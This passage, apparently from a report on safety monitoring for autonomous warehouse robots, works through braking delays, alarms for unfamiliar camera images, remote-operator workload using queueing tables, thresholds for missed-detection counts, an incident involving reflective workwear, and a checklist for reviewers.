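Here 0.75 metres is the robot's braking distance and 1.6 metres is how far the person walks while the robot brakes. Three frames at ten frames per second take up to 0.3 seconds, processing takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes take 0.08 seconds to build up force. These delays add up to 0.43 seconds, which is all the time available, so there is no margin for a lost frame or a worn brake.

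| Setting | Time available | Longest delay | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, three frames | 0.43 s | 0.43 s | None |
| 1.5 m/s, two frames | 0.43 s | 0.33 s | 0.10 s |
| 1.2 m/s, three frames | 0.69 s | 0.43 s | 0.26 s |
| 1.0 m/s, three frames | 0.88 s | 0.43 s | 0.45 s |

Acting on two frames would let the robots keep their speed, but they would make more needless stops, and one lost frame would use up the spare time. The team therefore chooses 1.0 metres a second and three frames. The delay then takes just under half the time available, which meets the process industry's rule of thumb. Journeys take 50% longer, so the team allows 1.5 metres a second in aisles where locked gates keep people out.

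At the lower speed, braking deceleration could fall from 1.5 to about 0.8 metres per second squared before the robot entered the clearance. Or, with good brakes, the person could approach at up to 2.7 metres a second. The margin for a faster approach matters because the walking speed of 1.6 metres a second comes from ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards around machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition, does not cover people who run, jump or fall. A worker sprinting towards the robot could still reach it before it stopped.

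The calculation also assumes that the robot does not speed up during the delay. According to Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), the new edition's formula for moving machines adds distance for possible acceleration. The warehouse team can avoid that addition only if something enforces the speed limit. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary of the standard for driverless industrial trucks, describes a requirement that trucks stop if they exceed their rated speed. The warehouse robots should likewise stop if they exceed 1.0 metres a second wherever people can walk.

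Motion and Mechatronics explains that engineers measure a new machine's response time by taking the highest of ten measurements. Ten stops have a 60 per cent chance of missing a delay that occurs in one stop out of 20, so the robots should also log the delay of every stop in service. The alarm sounds at most 0.35 seconds after the camera first misses the person, which leaves 0.53 seconds for the brakes. The team sets the brakes a deadline of 0.2 seconds, so that a brake that is getting slower misses the deadline well before it can hurt anyone.

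### Handling unfamiliar images

A separate monitor scores how much each camera image differs from the test images. If the score is too high, the robot immediately slows to 0.5 metres a second and alerts a remote operator, who decides whether it should return to normal speed, stay slow or stop. At the slower speed, the robot must detect a walking person at least 1.8 metres away to avoid them, compared with 2.8 metres at its normal speed.

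The slowdown has to come before the operator's decision. Koopman suggests in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a person taking over in a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it.

The operator's workload depends on the number of robots, the rate of false alarms and the time each alarm takes. With 0.2 false alarms per robot-hour and three minutes for each, the operator spends

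40 × 0.2 × 3 = 24 minutes of every hour

on false alarms. At 0.5 false alarms per robot-hour, they take the whole hour. The operator then has no time for real alarms, and the queue keeps growing.

Waits become long well before that point. The table uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula, which *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies to repair robots in space.

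| False alarms per robot-hour | Work per hour | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, two operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 min | 2 min | 8 s |
| 0.3 | 36 min | 4.5 min | 18 s |
| 0.4 | 48 min | 12 min | 34 s |
| 0.5 | 60 min | Grows without limit | 1 min |

The orbital study recommends planning for an average load of at most 60 to 70 per cent, because a system near full load cannot absorb a burst of work. A single warehouse operator would reach 60 per cent at 0.3 false alarms per robot-hour, not counting real alarms or breaks.

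Even these waits may be underestimates, because the formula assumes that people work at the same pace however busy they are. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier, and that including this effect made its simulation more accurate.

The formula also assumes that alarms are independent. If the lights fail in one aisle and 12 robots raise alarms together, the last robot waits 33 minutes for a single operator. Waymo had the same problem during the San Francisco power outage. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted in a commentary that some stopped cars were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. The warehouse system should therefore combine alarms from the same aisle into one request,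 such as "Aisle 14 is dark; 12 robots affected".

Few public figures show whether 0.2 is a realistic rate. All seven driverless-vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials with a single robot that ten robots would take between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of one operator's time, depending on the task. At the higher figure, 40 robots would need more than one operator.

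*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) sets a target for process plants of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and rates more than two as poor. The warehouse would produce 1.3 false alarms every ten minutes at the lower rate and 3.3 at the higher one. Under the guidance, other industries should adjust these figures, since a warehouse alarm may take more or less work than one in a chemical plant.

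The operator cannot make up for a poor monitor by watching all the robots. A study at Coventry University found that one person could supervise five vehicles without being overwhelmed, so an operator responsible for 40 will notice few robots except those that raise alarms.

The team gives the operator five minutes to accept a request. At 0.2 false alarms per robot-hour, about 15 per cent of requests would wait longer than that with one operator, but fewer than 1 per cent would with two. The team therefore trains a second person, who does other work until a request has waited for a minute. If nobody accepts within five minutes, the robot moves clear of any fire exit, navigating by its scanner alone, and then stops.

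Managers may be tempted to raise the threshold to meet a limit on false alarms. Koopman warns that counting requests for help harms safety if staff are under pressure to reduce them. The team should reduce false alarms by testing the robots in more conditions, and should change the threshold only with evidence that the monitor still detects unfamiliar scenes.

The staff time that robots require also affects whether they are worth having. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that needed staff to load, receive and clean them. Once the simulation included this time, every robot fleet had more late deliveries than human staff alone.

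### Counting missed detections

In testing, the camera network missed one person per 100 robot-hours, which would be 6.4 a day across the fleet. In service, staff count misses by watching the recording after each braking alarm and confirming whether the object was a person. This count leaves out anyone both the camera and the scanner missed, so staff also check a sample of ordinary recordings every month.

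By the earlier calculation for rate triggers, a 10 per cent rise takes about 640 expected misses to detect, or 100 days. A doubling takes about ten, which the fleet reaches in under two days. One threshold cannot serve both purposes, so the team sets two:

- **More than 21 misses in 1,280 robot-hours (two days).** An unchanged network would exceed this limit about twice a year by chance. If the miss rate doubled, the first full two-day count would have a 79 per cent chance of exceeding it.
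- **More than 682 misses in 64,000 robot-hours (100 days).** This is the limit calculated earlier for detecting a 10 per cent rise.

The review deadlines depend on how many extra misses would occur during the review. A doubled miss rate adds 6.4 misses a day, so the fleet manager has one hour to limit the robots to 0.5 metres a second in shared aisles, and the safety-case owner has one working day to review the recordings. A 10 per cent rise adds only about nine misses in two weeks, which is a reasonable time for a careful review after 100 days of counting.

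Even at the baseline rate of 6.4 misses a day, the camera network would miss about 2,300 people a year, and the scanner and brakes would have to prevent any collisions. The braking monitor is therefore a safeguard as well as a check. If every missed person were on a collision course, protection would have to work more than 2,299 times in 2,300 to keep contacts below one a year. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 7,000 independent trials without a failure. The real requirement is lower because many of these people will be walking away or standing to one side. The team would need to measure how much lower, and may find it easier to improve the camera network.

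### The finished entries

All values in this table are illustrative.

| Field | Detecting people | Unfamiliar images | Fleet miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The camera network detects anyone within 4 m | Camera images resemble those in the tests | The network misses no more than 1 person per 100 robot-hours |
| Signal and update rate | Scanner objects compared with camera detections, ten times a second; a late frame or scan counts as a missed detection | Image score, ten times a second; no new score for half a second counts as an alarm | Confirmed misses and robot-hours, updated daily; a missing upload prompts a call to the site |
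| Threshold | Object unidentified in three consecutive frames | Score above a limit calibrated to give at most 0.2 false alarms per robot-hour | More than 21 misses in 1,280 robot-hours, or more than 682 in 64,000 |
| Response and deadline | Full braking within 0.2 s of the alarm | Slow to 0.5 m/s within 1 s; stop if no operator accepts within 5 min | After 21: limit speed to 0.5 m/s within an hour, review within one working day. After 682: review within two weeks |
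| Resolving authority | Shift supervisor, who checks the aisle and restarts the robot | Remote operator for one robot; shift supervisor for a whole aisle | Safety-case owner, who alone may lift the speed limit |

The braking deadline is valid only at speeds up to 1.0 metres per second, so the specification also needs an entry for the speed limit. As with the taxiing aircraft, only the safety-case owner may change a threshold.

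### New workwear on the night shift

One Monday, an agency sends 12 workers in black clothing with reflective strips on the arms and legs. The team tested the network only with people in plain clothes and ordinary safety vests.

Road tests suggest this could cause trouble. In tests reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three cars with automatic emergency braking towards a dummy at 25 miles an hour in the dark. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, two of the cars did not slow down at all, even with added street lighting. The third car avoided a collision in all but one trial across all the clothing tested. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in later night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.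 The warehouse robots have different sensors, so their team would need to run its own tests.

**The braking monitor works.** At 22:14, one of the new workers steps out 4 metres in front of a robot and walks towards it. The scanner finds an object, but the camera network reports nothing in three frames. The robot stops about 1.5 metres from the worker. At the original speed, the gap would have been about 30 centimetres. The supervisor checks the worker and the sensors, records a missed person and restarts the robot.

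The image monitor raises an alarm on only one robot, because a worker usually takes up a small part of the picture and the rest of the aisle looks normal. The alarm occurs when that robot's lamp shines on two workers at close range and their reflective strips glare. The robot slows down and sends the picture to the operator.

The operator could easily see a few bright patches and reply that the aisle is clear. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes a similar mistake in Austin, Texas. A stopped Waymo car sent a remote agent a query about whether the vehicle it had detected was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. In the warehouse, the operator's reply can therefore end the slowdown but can never switch off braking triggered by the scanner.

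**The fleet count detects the pattern.** Suppose the new clothing causes eight extra misses a night. The count reaches 22 on Tuesday night, and within the hour the fleet manager limits the robots to 0.5 metres a second. On Wednesday, the safety-case owner finds that 12 of the 22 missed people were wearing the strips.

The supervisor could have noticed this on Monday. If the new workers were a fifth of the people on site and clothing made no difference, the chance of five missed people in a row all wearing strips would be about 1 in 3,000. The team should therefore let the supervisor order the fleet-wide speed limit without waiting for the count.

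The robots stay slow while engineers retrain the network and test it with the new clothing. Workers keep wearing the strips, which help forklift drivers see them. After the update, the team starts a new count.

Retraining alone would leave the warehouse exposed to the next change of clothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against placing all the responsibility on the component that made the final visible error. Here, the agency changed the clothing and nobody told the safety-case owner. The specification needs one more entry requiring the site manager to report new workwear before anyone wears it near the robots.

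### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can find many faults without understanding the camera network. The faulty entries below are invented.

| Check | Faulty entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Could a reading show that the assumption is false? | "The robot navigates safely" | No particular reading would contradict it |
| Does the signal change when the assumption fails? | "Confidence of the camera network" | The network can be confident that an occupied aisle is empty |
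| Does a missing signal cause an alarm? | "Brake if the scanner reports an object" | A disconnected scanner reports nothing |
| Does the longest delay fit the time available? | "Average delay 0.3 s at 1.5 m/s" | Some delays may exceed the 0.43 s available |
| How often would chance trigger the alarm? | "More than 7 misses in a day" | An unchanged network would exceed this on 31% of days |
| Does the deadline state what must have happened? | "Respond within two seconds" | At 1.0 m/s, the robot could travel 2 m before it starts to brake |
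| Does the response work without the part in doubt? | "If images look unfamiliar, drive to the charging bay" | The robot would steer by the same camera |
| Can people keep up when alarms arrive together? | "The operator answers within one minute" | Twelve separate requests would take one operator 36 minutes |
| Can the authority decide without a conflict of interest? | "The shift manager may raise the threshold if deliveries are late" | The manager gains from having fewer alarms |
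| Does the event end only when someone has resolved it? | "Resume when the score returns to normal" | The score may fall because the robot has turned to face a wall |
| Do changes on site reopen the entry? | "Review every January" | New workwear may arrive in March |
| Did the tests include the response? | "The alarm sounded in 300 of 300 tests" | Nobody measured whether the robot stopped in time |

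Entries that depend on people also need a practical trial. HPOG, a human-factors group in the oil and gas industry, says anyone who has to act on an alarm should be able to notice it in all conditions and quickly understand its cause and seriousness. They should also know what to do next, have time to do it, and know when the situation is back to normal. The reviewer can show a sample request to an operator who has never seen the entry and ask what they would do.

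The reviewer should also look for components that several entries depend on. In this warehouse, the braking monitor and the fleet count both depend on the scanners. If dust gradually blinds the scanners, the robots will no longer brake for people the camera has missed, and the recorded miss rate will fall even though the fleet has become more dangerous.

A lower limit on the count would help expose this. If the true rate were unchanged, a two-day count below five misses would occur in fewer than one check in 200. A count that low should therefore prompt someone to test the scanners, although it could also mean that the network has improved or that fewer people were in the aisles. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect teams to review every monitored criterion regularly, even when none has reached its trigger. Such a review could reveal a gradual fall before the count reached the lower limit.
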